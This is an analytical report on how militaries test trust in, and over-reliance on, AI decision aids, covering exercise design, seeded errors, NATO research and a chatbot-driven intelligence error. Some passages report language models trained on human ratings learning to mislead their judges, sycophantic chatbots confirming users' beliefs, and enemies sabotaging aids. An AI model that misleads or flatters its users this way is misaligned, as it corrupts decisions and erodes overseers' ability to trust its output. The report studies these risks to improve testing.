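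Exercise controllers work from a list of scheduled events and step in to keep the action on course. They often have to simulate equipment that does not exist yet, and the simulated version may perform better than the real equipment would. In one Marine Corps experiment, people with radios stood in for remote sensors and never raised a false alarm. McCue concluded that such an experiment could prove only that it helps to have many perfect sensors. He recommended giving the simulated sensors a miss rate and a false alarm rate, even arbitrary ones.

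Exercise rules can prevent the failure that most needs testing, which for an aid that identifies targets is friendly fire. When troops fired heavy weapons, controllers reported the incoming fire only to observers on the other side, so the troops could almost never hit their own. When someone pointed this out, the response was that friendly fire is bad and anything that reduces it must be good.

An enemy who is free to choose when and how to attack can undo much of this planning. The first Project Convergence had no live opposing force, and the Army promised to add one the following year.

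### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million war game that US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August of that year to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. It combined live and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts up to then.

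Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, Red. He knew that the American side, Blue, could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had airfield towers signal with lights. He then struck first, and the simulated US Navy battle group lost in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability* (2024).

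According to Van Riper's (2002) *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers counted four ships destroyed, none of either kind. Van Riper writes that they reached this count by working backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

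Red also could not start major attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Red's staff, bypassing Van Riper. The controllers had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to take them all. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location until his planned death on 9 August. The controllers did some of this because live units were due to act on fixed dates and the simulated battle had to reach the right stage in time.

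The scripting spoiled the evidence about one decision aid. Blue planned with "operational net assessment", which drew on a database about the enemy, and Blue's commander cited a proposed special forces raid as evidence that the method worked. Van Riper reports that exercise staff had supplied the information for the raid directly and only later tied it to the database.

The free-play phase was more informative. In mid-July, Blue's analysts recorded that Red seemed to be training to hit a major US ship with several weapons at once. Red then rehearsed its attack with about two thirds of the aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. Blue seems to have had a correct warning and failed to act on it, and this came to light only because Red was free to attack.

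Van Riper was hardly neutral, but the Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Defense Department, shared some of his doubts. Its reviewers heard only short briefings on the results and did not assess the event's design. They found that the command had not separated what happened from opinions about it. They also had trouble understanding what the net assessment was. They were more impressed that the command had linked more than 50 simulations and that a small group of specialists had quickly turned one service's headquarters into an effective joint one.

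An exercise sometimes has to be restarted after an early defeat. McCue argues that the defeat should count as at least as valid as the later victory, because it came from free play. He warns that people tend to remember only the second attempt, and that opponents who expect to replay the battle until they lose may stop trying.

### The organisers' reply

Organisers can answer that early events exist to find out whether the parts work together. Gen. Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command in 2020, said of Project Convergence, "It's OK to fail." He and other officials told C4ISRNet about the missed attacks and the trouble they had connecting ground units to aircraft. Their openness is a good reply to a charge of concealment. Connecting the parts first also makes sense, because nobody can test whether a crew would catch a bad recommendation until recommendations reach the crew.

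But the failures the Army reported were equipment failures, which are easier to see than a mistaken approval. The reply also depends on a harder test taking place before the system is widely used, but the Army declared its new command network ready to scale while evaluators were still working on the results of Capstone 6.

Operational testing, in which government testers assess a system in realistic conditions before full-rate production, is supposed to be that harder test. DoD (2024) issued a manual on how to do this for AI. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for the earlier, developmental stage, lists calibrated trust among the things to test. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the office that oversees operational testing to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law does not require. A November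 memorandum called for less test oversight across the department. The department may therefore end up relying on service experiments for more of its evidence than their organisers intended.

### Which way the setting pushes reliance

Including few or no wrong recommendations in an exercise raises the acceptance rate, because accepting sound advice is correct. It probably also raises real reliance as the event goes on, since people check an aid less after a run of good advice. If no recommendations are wrong, the over-reliance rate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

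The effect of being watched depends on what operators think the watchers want. Assessors looking for mistakes would probably lower reliance on wrong advice, although the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable did not do significantly better. Leaders who hope to see a new system work would probably increase that reliance. The Army Secretary said that at Yuma he had concentrated on the ten people at the front of the room. When McCue asked participants in experiments about a puzzling action, they might answer, "We thought you wanted us to do that." But he also saw young Marines tell a general that equipment the general favoured would not work for them.

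The Defense Science Board advised choosing participants who could become "agents of change". This is a good way to spread an idea through an army, but such people are likely to be keener on the technology than the average soldier, which would raise both trust scores and reliance. Choosing the most skilled operators instead should reduce over-reliance, because they are better able to spot errors.

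**Novelty.** People probably rely less on a new tool than they would after it had worked well for a year. Some Marines who received new equipment without training or set procedures did not use it at all. But people can also be enthusiastic about a new tool that doesn't help them. In one Marine Corps trial, participants said they liked an experimental gun sight but shot worse with it than with a conventional one.

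An exercise removes the dangers of combat, which reduces both the harm that checking the system's advice could prevent and the harm that the delay could cause. An officer approving a distant strike loses little by killing simulated civilians, but the organisers still time the decision, so the officer has less reason to check and should rely on the system more. At an air-defence console, a delay in combat could kill the crew. An exercise removes that danger, so the crew has more reason to check and may rely on the system less.

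Several of these effects work against each other, so nobody can correct an event's acceptance rate by adding or subtracting a few points.

### What ten caught errors would prove

Suppose an event produces ten wrong recommendations and the crews catch them all. If crews actually missed 26% of such errors, they would still catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. For n wrong recommendations, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

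| Wrong recommendations, all caught | Highest miss rate that still fits (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the crews missed one of the ten errors, the limit would rise to about 39%. The formula also assumes that the ten cases are independent. If two crews caught five errors each, and each crew was either careful throughout or careless throughout, there would be only two independent observations, and the limit would be 78%.

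This evidence is slow to collect when the tool is good. The best tool in DASH 3 produced valid plans 97% of the time, and at that rate it would take about 2,000 plans to get 59 bad ones. In 2020 the Army Secretary told visitors to Yuma that they might have seen only the fourth repetition and should come back "when there's 400". He was talking about training the AI, but testing the people who use it also takes many repetitions.

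### Laboratory and survey experiments under the same test

Laboratory experiments give participants many more chances to follow wrong advice than demonstrations do. In the cockpit experiment, 39 students each received six wrong directives, for a total of 234 opportunities for error, and the West Point study had roughly 258 trials with wrong AI advice. Some surveys, such as Lushenko's at the war colleges, include no recommendations at all, so they provide no more of these chances than a demonstration does.

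Most laboratory studies, however, share the other four problems. Participants know that researchers are recording them. They are often students who signed up for course credit, they have known the aid for minutes or hours, and nobody will die if they are wrong. A larger sample does not reduce these problems, because it narrows only the statistical uncertainty.

Laboratory experiments also don't test a full staff. The experiments on two-person crews found no benefit from a second person, but they can't show how well a whole headquarters would do. An hour-long session also can't reproduce the fatigue of an operation's second week, which probably makes people miss more errors. Large exercises have real staffs and real fatigue, so they could fill both gaps if their organisers also controlled the automation's errors.

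### An exercise that could measure misses

The remedy is to seed errors and count how many the crews miss. Suppose six crews each handle 50 recommendations a day for ten days, and the controllers make 2% of the 3,000 recommendations wrong. That gives 60 seeded errors, or about one per crew per day. If the crews miss six, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 21%, or somewhat wider because each crew is counted repeatedly. The seeds should include missing alerts as well as false ones, since people who learn to catch one kind may still overlook the other.

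The operators must not know which recommendations are wrong. Neither should the vendor's engineers, who might repair the fault, nor the observers, who might give a hint. Commanders can still warn everyone in advance that exercises sometimes contain wrong advice, because the Berlin experiments found that a general warning alone does little. Analysts should report the first seeded error separately from later ones, because crews will be more suspicious after the first.

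Faults are easier to seed in some kinds of advice than in others. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can, at least in principle, verify whether software has identified a vehicle correctly, but that plans from generative AI are harder to check. Controllers could seed a plan with a definite fault, such as a weapon that cannot reach its target, but this would not show whether officers notice a plan that is merely poor. Seeded targets are unsuitable for live firing unless a separate safety officer can stop the shot.

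The enemy should be free to exploit any error that a crew misses, so that the result includes the consequences. The Defense Science Board wanted aggressive and competent opponents at every step, and smaller, more frequent experiments. But experiments with such opponents are hard to run in large numbers. McCue writes that experiments with two opposing forces seldom reach five repetitions, and that observing one series properly took about a fifth of the available people. Placing many seeded errors in each run would get more from the few runs that a service can conduct.

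Some crews should do the same work without the aid, to show how many errors people make unassisted. If the same crews must do both, McCue advises running the version with the new equipment first, so that any benefit from practice goes to the version without it. The organisers should decide beforehand what miss rate would be unacceptable, and afterwards publish the measured rate and the number of planted errors it is based on. They should also publish the share of correct advice that crews refused, because a crew that expects traps can catch every error by rejecting all advice.

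No published event appears to have done all of this. The closest may be the regular battles at the Army's National Training Center in California, where the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays a free-acting enemy against visiting brigades. The regiment jams radios and listens in on drone feeds. It has also used AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and issue fake orders, according to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026). A fake order works much like a seeded error, since the receiving unit does not know it is false. Capt. Jake Thomas, who heads the regiment's information warfare section, said it was seeing "an over-reliance on technology".

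Thomas mainly complains that units struggle when their networks fail, which is different from accepting wrong advice. These battles are also training, so the visiting units come to improve and are not selected as a sample. But the regiment knows which orders it faked and could count how many the units obeyed. Breaking Defense does not report such a count.

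## NATO research on human-autonomy teaming

Researchers could use seeded errors to test a NATO headquarters as they could an American brigade, but the officer who receives the advice may come from a different country than the people who built and tested the software. NATO studies how people work with such software mainly through its Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network of national laboratories.

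NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* reports that more than 5,000 scientists, engineers and researchers in this network carried out more than 400 activities that year. Countries choose which activities to join and pay for their own share. The Human Factors and Medicine panel, one of eight bodies that run the programme, handles most of the work on trust in machines, and its groups have codes such as HFM-247. National laboratories run the experiments, so each experiment has its own task, participants and measures. The joint products are mostly models and recommendations.

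### Software as a teammate

HFM-247 worked on "human-autonomy teaming", which means designing software to exchange goals and reasons with its operator, somewhat as a colleague would. Chiou and Lee explain the idea's appeal to researchers in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a later NATO symposium. Older work on trust assumed a high-performing machine that did a well-defined job under human supervision, but newer AI often does not fit that description.

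The American contribution came partly from NASA. In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Shively (2017) set out four aims: a conceptual model, tests of its principles, reusable design patterns and a reusable software agent. In the model, the agent sits between the operator and the automation. It shows plans with their goals, the risks to those goals and ways to reduce the risks. The operator can ask it to compare two options, explain a recommendation or predict the effect of a change. For example, an air-defence operator could ask why a track is labelled hostile, learn that the label depends on speed alone, and ask how many seconds would remain if the crew waited for a transponder reply.

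NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a summary of the same work, argues that this exchange lets people trust automation more when appropriate and less when not. The design was meant to do this, but experiments elsewhere only partly support the claim. In the Australian vehicle studies, for example, explanations helped people accept good advice from a weak aid but did not stop them from following bad advice from a strong one.

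HFM-247 also wanted the division of work to be adjustable during a task. For example, an operator might identify every track by hand on a quiet night but let the software label the obvious ones during a raid. Greater autonomy can also mean giving a machine a goal and letting it choose the method, in which case it may do something unexpected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested this with 82 participants in a virtual military mission, varying how transparent their robot was and how its unexpected behaviour turned out. Varying the two separately matters because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the robot's decision was sensible, so it is a poor reason to trust or distrust the robot.

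Team design patterns are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide a job, including who may interrupt whom and when work changes hands. In *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems*, Van Diggelen (2019) used a naval example from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, in which small boats start moving towards a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, a fast one is probably an attack craft, and a low, slow object in the air is probably a drone.

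Under one possible pattern, software labels every contact and an operator approves each shot. Under another, the software deals with drones by itself and refers only boats, which may have civilians aboard, to the operator. Lawyers, engineers and crews can compare such patterns before anyone writes code. TNO is still developing the method, and *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns with levels of automation to give designers a shared language. But designers cannot tell from a pattern whether the operator who approves each shot will look at the evidence first.

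### Dutch experiments on wrong advice

TNO researchers have tested what happens to trust after software gives wrong advice. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), participants carried out a mission in an environment like a first-person shooter game, advised by a software teammate. After one piece of wrong advice, the software displayed a message admitting the mistake. For some participants the message also explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which caused the error; for others it expressed regret, did both, or did neither.

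The researchers measured trust before the error, after it and after the message. Trust recovered significantly only when the message expressed regret, and it recovered more when the message also included an explanation.

This result is worrying for calibration. The explanation gives participants a reason to check the label on anyone carrying an allied weapon. The expression of regret contains no information about the software's accuracy, yet it did more to restore trust. This could still improve calibration if a single error had pushed trust below the level the software's accuracy justified. To find out, researchers would have to count how often people followed right and wrong advice afterwards.

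Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt then ran the same experiment on a civilian group and a military group, and reported both in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. Participants searched a house online with advice from a software teammate, which gave wrong advice halfway through. Every participant received advice both with and without a statement of uncertainty, but only some received an apology after the error.

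Statements of uncertainty raised trust in both groups. Among civilians, trust also fell less when the wrong advice had come with such a statement, and it recovered more after an apology. Neither of these two effects appeared in the military group. Kox and colleagues concluded that designers should consider organisational culture. This is plausible because soldiers may care less about an apology than about their immediate safety. However, an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another by chance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

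Both experiments mainly concern trust as an attitude. They show that wording can move it, but they give no over-reliance rate.

### A German test of an intelligence tool

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, tested whether an AI tool improves an analyst's work. Nitzl and colleagues gave 30 people from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies 50 news articles and 30 minutes. The subject was the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of poison gas.

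Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were unrelated to it. One group had an AI search that accepted whole questions, automatic summaries, and highlighting of names, places and dates. The control group used the same screen, but with an ordinary keyword search, and saw the first words of each paragraph.

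Participants spent 25 minutes answering questions, citing a source for each answer. In the last five minutes, they used NATO's five-point scale to rate how likely certain statements were, and gave their confidence as high, medium or low. The group with AI produced better assessments and its probability ratings were closer to the experts', but it was no more confident than the control group.

The researchers asked participants how confident they were given the quality of the information available, and both groups had the same 50 articles. It was therefore reasonable for the group that did better work to report no more confidence than the other, though this may look like under-trust.

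The experiment by Nitzl's team shows the benefit of good assistance, but it does not show how analysts respond to bad assistance, because the team planted no errors in the tool's output. With some settings, the tool's summaries added too much knowledge from the language model's training data, so an analyst who read only the summary might cite an article for a claim it does not contain. This weakness would suit a test of bad assistance because every answer needed a source, so researchers could count these errors exactly. One co-author works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, which is a further reason for people with no commercial interest in such tools to run the test.

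### What counts as human control

A later NATO research effort examined whether a person has real control over an AI system. It began with an exploratory team that included TNO, NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Germany's Fraunhofer and the Swedish defence research agency FOI. The task group HFM-330 then studied the question for four years and published its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025.

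Boardman and McNeish describe the group's approach from Dstl's perspective in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Under this approach, humans have control if they can make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. The exploratory team had divided this ability into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table gives example questions an evaluator might ask about each dimension at an air-defence console.

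| Dimension | Question for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the operator hold fire or wait, as well as approve? |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Can the operator correct a label or stop a launch? |
| Time | How many seconds separate the label from the deadline? |
| Understanding of the situation | Can the operator describe the airspace if the screen goes blank? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the operator know which readings produced the label? |
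| Ability to predict | Can the operator foresee what the software will do if the track turns? |

These dimensions describe what a person can do, whereas automation bias is a failure to use that ability, as when the students in the cockpit experiment followed directives that the gauges contradicted. A system can therefore do well on much of this list and still have a high over-reliance rate.

The framework is better at identifying the opposite case, which diplomats call nominal human control. A person is present to satisfy a policy or take the blame, but has too little time or knowledge to affect the outcome. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that errors caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. On their view, if the operators of Israel's Lavender system had no time to verify targets, the resulting deaths came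 from wrongful use of the system.

They also separate weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The distinction is useful for assigning blame but hard to apply to people like the Berlin students, who opened every necessary reading and still could not report what the readings showed. They propose remedies such as software that prompts users to reflect before accepting advice.

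Sometimes nobody can supervise a system in real time, because an enemy is jamming communications, missiles arrive too fast or there are too many vehicles. Boardman and McNeish write that people may then have to exercise control beforehand. This can mean limiting where, when and how the system acts, and specifying when it must stop. Some researchers call such arrangements work agreements. A commander must then judge how the software will behave in every situation that might arise over the next six hours, rather than whether one label is right. Patriot units faced this problem in 2003, when a false missile track met the conditions for automatic fire.

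The HFM-330 report identifies 17 possible methods for keeping human control, including design guidelines, training and measures of situation awareness, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. A "bowtie" model relates the methods to individuals, systems, organisations and society. The group stresses that no solution is universal and hopes the methods will lead to further research, so they are unproven candidates for testing.

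### Advice from another country's system

Two officers in a coalition can receive identical advice and be right to respond differently. Suppose country A considers shooting down a harmless aircraft 4 times as bad as missing an attacker, and country B considers it 19 times as bad. A should then fire when the probability that a track is hostile exceeds 80%, and B when it exceeds 95%, by the earlier formula. If A's software puts a track at 90% and recommends firing, an officer from B who agrees has followed wrong advice by B's rules. Researchers therefore can't compute a coalition's over-reliance rate until they decide whose rules apply. A status aid that shows the 90% avoids this problem because each country can apply its own threshold.

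National policies also differ in wording. Boardman and McNeish list terms for the human role that range from "participation" and "supervision" to "control" and "judgment", and note that states have not agreed on a definition. Britain opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves room for disagreement about any particular system.

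If one country trains its crews to spot false labels and its ally trains crews to spot missing ones, a mixed crew might catch more errors than either country's crew, provided its members speak up. But an officer who trained on a different system may not know how an ally's software fails, and the ally may keep its test results secret.

An officer may also mistake a difference in values for a malfunction. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a study by TNO and the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes between a robot that makes a mistake and one that makes a choice its human partner dislikes. If an ally's automated planner sends a convoy by a fast but exposed road, it may have weighed speed against safety as its designers intended, in which case better sensors would not fix the problem.

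Sharing data can also lead a commander to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and a system that is right 80% of the time calls it hostile. The probability that it is hostile rises to 80%. If another country's system, independent and equally accurate, agrees, the probability rises to 94%, enough to pass a 90% threshold. If the second system has only copied the first one's label, the probability is still 80%, but the commander sees two allies in agreement.

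Comparing trust across countries would also require a common measure. NATO has standard scales for the probability of an event and for an analyst's confidence, as the German experiment shows, but neither measures trust in a machine. A questionnaire about a "battle buddy", such as the one from Picatinny Arsenal, may mean something different in Dutch or Turkish. Counting how often people follow wrong advice avoids the translation problem.

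None of the Dutch or German experiments above gave officers from several countries the same wrong advice. The British and Canadian operators in the Air Force's DASH 3 worked alongside Americans, but the published results do not compare the three nationalities. Horowitz and Kahn's survey covered nine countries, but its participants were members of the public who worked alone.

### NATO's version of Maven

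NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which commands the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months from the statement of requirements and that it expected to start using the system within 30 days. HFM-330 had already been working for years, and its report appeared nearly nine months after the purchase.

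The difference in speed is partly reasonable, because a task group studies general principles and a headquarters needs software. But the research could have shaped how NATO tested Maven with its staff. No evaluation of how much staff trust or rely on the system appears to be public, though NATO may have conducted one privately. The purchase announcement described functions such as combining intelligence and supporting targeting and planning, but gave no error rates.

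Other NATO work on command software is no substitute for experiments on automation bias and trust calibration. ANTICIPE, which NATO STO highlighted in 2024, is a prototype for exploring how AI could improve command decisions. NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence presented a paper on human-machine teaming at the operational level, which it describes as a discussion of how people and machines can combine their strengths (NATO C2COE, 2025).

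A trust evaluation could introduce deliberate errors into the staff exercises that NATO already runs. To test whether officers trust an ally's system differently from their own country's, controllers could show them the same recommendation but randomly vary which of the two it appeared to come from. This design needs only two groups, whereas comparing all 32 member countries with one another would take far more officers than a headquarters has.

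## Detecting advice that is subtly wrong

A controller who plants an error in a staff exercise knows which recommendation is wrong and can tell the staff afterwards. Outside an exercise, nobody has a list of the recommendations that rest on a database ten years out of date, or of the intelligence reports that contain a fact invented by a chatbot. Such errors look plausible and tend to repeat, because the same flaw in the software or its data will affect similar cases. The Air Force saw a mild form of this problem when a planning tool chose an infrared-guided weapon for cloudy weather.

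### What the experiments assume

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers scatter the wrong advice at random, so the aid's record is a fair guide to the next case. They also put the contradicting evidence on the participant's screen, and many reveal each mistake soon afterwards, through feedback or an obvious consequence. Exceptions include Mercado's study of vehicle planning, in which the agent went wrong because it lacked information that the operator had, and Holbrook's study, in which participants never learned whether they were right.

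| Cause of the wrong advice | Do errors fall at random? | Can the operator see the contradiction on the screen? | Does the error soon come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experiment | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Stale data | No, they fall on whatever has changed since the last update | Only if the display shows a date or a current image | Perhaps only after a strike |
| Fabricated content | Partly; some questions invite invention more than others | Only if the reader opens the original source | When someone goes back to that source |
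| Aims that differ from the commander's | No, they fall where the aims conflict | Rarely, if the same adviser supplies the reasons | Possibly never, because the result may look like an ordinary outcome |

Suppose one site in 200 changes its use each year, and a target list contains 1,000 sites. Analysts last reviewed 900 of them a year ago and the other 100 ten years ago. On average, about 4.5 of the recently reviewed entries and 4.9 of the older ones will be wrong. The list is about 99% accurate, but a commander who knows only that figure has no reason to check the older entries first, even though checking those 100 would expose about half of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking the whole list.

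Systematic errors are easier to find than random ones for someone who knows their cause, but harder for an officer who judges one entry at a time. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how often the data behind a system changes, and warn that operators cannot always see the system's performance degrade. A second reviewer helps only if they check a different source, because everyone who consults the same outdated record will miss the same error.

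### Fifty errors in ten thousand

Good software also makes errors rare, so any given challenge is less likely to be right. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and officers challenge 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They would make 30 justified challenges and about 498 unjustified ones, so only about 6% of their challenges would be right.

In a laboratory where 20% of the advice was wrong, the same officers would make 1,200 justified challenges and 400 unjustified ones, so 75% of their challenges would be justified. Their ability to tell good advice from bad is the same in both settings.

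If each challenge takes ten minutes to resolve, the officers spend 88 hours finding 30 errors, or nearly three hours per error. For 56% of the officers, the first ten challenges will all be unfounded. They won't hear about the 20 wrong recommendations that nobody challenged, unless one has a visible consequence. An officer who keeps challenging sees sound strikes delayed and colleagues irritated, but rarely sees the harm done when a wrong recommendation goes unchallenged.

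The table uses signal detection theory to show what happens when officers respond by becoming more reluctant to object. It holds their sensitivity constant (d′ = 1.90, counting a challenge to wrong advice as a hit) and changes only how readily they challenge advice.

| Good advice challenged | Wrong advice challenged | Errors caught, out of 50 | Unjustified challenges | Share of challenges that are right |
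|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30 | 498 | 6% |
| 1% | 33% | 17 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 6 | 10 | 37% |

Officers who are reluctant to object look better on the measure that they and their superiors can most easily see, the share of their objections that prove right. But they also let through 44 errors instead of 20.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching for an object differs from judging advice, but experiments with frequent wrong advice probably also overstate how often people catch wrong advice when it is rare.

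Staying silent may be the right policy. If officers refused every recommendation they doubted, accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 94.8%. Under the earlier commander's nine-to-one weighting of wrongful shots against misses, refusing would prevent 270 units of harm and cause 498. It would do more good than harm only if a wrongful shot were about 17 times as bad as a miss. A commander might well rate a strike on a school as far worse than that, but the officer has to know that the target could be a school.

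As software becomes more accurate, a smaller share of officers' challenges is right. If it made 5 errors in 10,000 recommendations and officers kept the same habits, fewer than 1% of their challenges would be right. Officers could keep challenging if each challenge took only seconds, or if the display pointed them towards the risky cases, such as targets with old data. Deliberately inserting errors would also let vigilant officers find mistakes more often.

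### Aids that an enemy may have sabotaged

An enemy who tampers with an aid can choose which advice will be wrong, and will presumably choose the cases where an error does the most damage and a check is least likely. In the 1990s, the US Air Force funded research on this problem, called "aided adversarial decision making", meaning decisions that people make with a computer's help while an opponent tries to interfere. Llinas, Drury and colleagues described the early work in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (1998).

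Such an opponent can benefit whether operators trust an aid too much or too little. Corrupted advice does harm if operators keep following it, but a few conspicuous failures may also be enough to make them abandon an aid that is still mostly right, as the students looking for camouflaged soldiers did after seeing ordinary mistakes.

The programme's most widely used product is the trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Its origin helps explain why it includes statements that seem odd for a machine, such as that the system is "deceptive" or behaves in an "underhanded manner". Most researchers now use it where sabotage is not a concern.

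Bisantz and Seong (2001), in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision-aids under different framing conditions*, studied people working with a fallible aid and varied the explanation for its failures, including sabotage and faults in hardware or software. The explanation matters for calibration because a broken sensor may fail predictably, while a saboteur can adapt. But people who have heard that sabotage is possible differ from a crew that has had no warning, so the experiment is better evidence of how suspicion affects trust than of how suspicion starts.

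In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a study at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) asked whether busy people act on their suspicions. The experiment used a simulated command-and-control setting and varied participants' workload and how much reason they had to trust the automation. Participants who trusted the automation more used it more, as earlier studies had found, but this link was weaker under a heavy workload. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) appear to have published the same work as *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*.

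If people keep using automation they distrust because they are too busy to do without it, a warning that the enemy may have altered the data will help most when they have less to do. An enemy could therefore wait for a raid, when they are busy. But the result concerns how much people use a suspect system, and using it less is a crude defence. Someone who halves their use because one item in a hundred may be false will discard mostly sound information and may still accept the false item.

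### Persuasive wrong answers

Language models easily produce fluent arguments for false conclusions, a kind of error that older studies barely examined. The experiments on this error have used civilians, mostly online.

Defense One (2026) highlighted research on "cognitive surrender" at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people, across three experiments, short reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with no chatbot, and an incorrect one lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when it misled them. Payments and feedback improved performance in a later experiment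 but did not remove the pattern.

The fall in accuracy cannot establish that people knew the AI was wrong when they relied on it, although Defense One reported that they did. The finding is still uncomfortable, because people skipped a check that needed only a minute's thought and the information in the puzzles.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true, using either a language model's explanation or the search-engine passages behind it. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who read the explanations were faster, but they relied on them too much when they were wrong. Showing both the explanation and the passages was no better than showing the passages alone, which suggests that putting sources beside a recommendation may not make it safe. Checking sources also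 takes more effort than the air traffic controllers' glance at a side view, because someone who has just read a persuasive paragraph must choose to read several more.

An adviser's aims can differ from its user's even when nobody has sabotaged it. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which rewards answers that people approve of, including wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Without anyone intending it, the models became better at convincing people who had three to ten minutes to judge an answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a long text and by 18.3% for computer programs.

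A model trained to please may also confirm what its user already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. An intelligence analyst with a suspicion about a ship would be in much the same position if the chatbot gave answers that fit the suspicion instead of testing it.

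### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US forces prepared to intercept the ship, then called off the operation after officials determined that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

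Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's article, reports that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), an activist newsletter drawing on the same article, adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

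If the chatbot's claim was passed on in a standard-format report, that may matter more than the original mistake. Officers take the standard format as a sign that analysts have vetted the contents. A reader further up the chain would not have known that the central claim came from a chatbot, and so would have had no particular reason to apply any caution they had about machine advice. Experiments that tell participants the advice comes from an AI cannot reproduce that situation.

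Keating calls the incident a seemingly textbook example of automation bias. The diagnosis is plausible, but it assumes the analyst checked less than the case warranted, and Keating also writes that CNN's report leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst may never have read the manifest, or may have read it and accepted the chatbot's interpretation of an ambiguous entry. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

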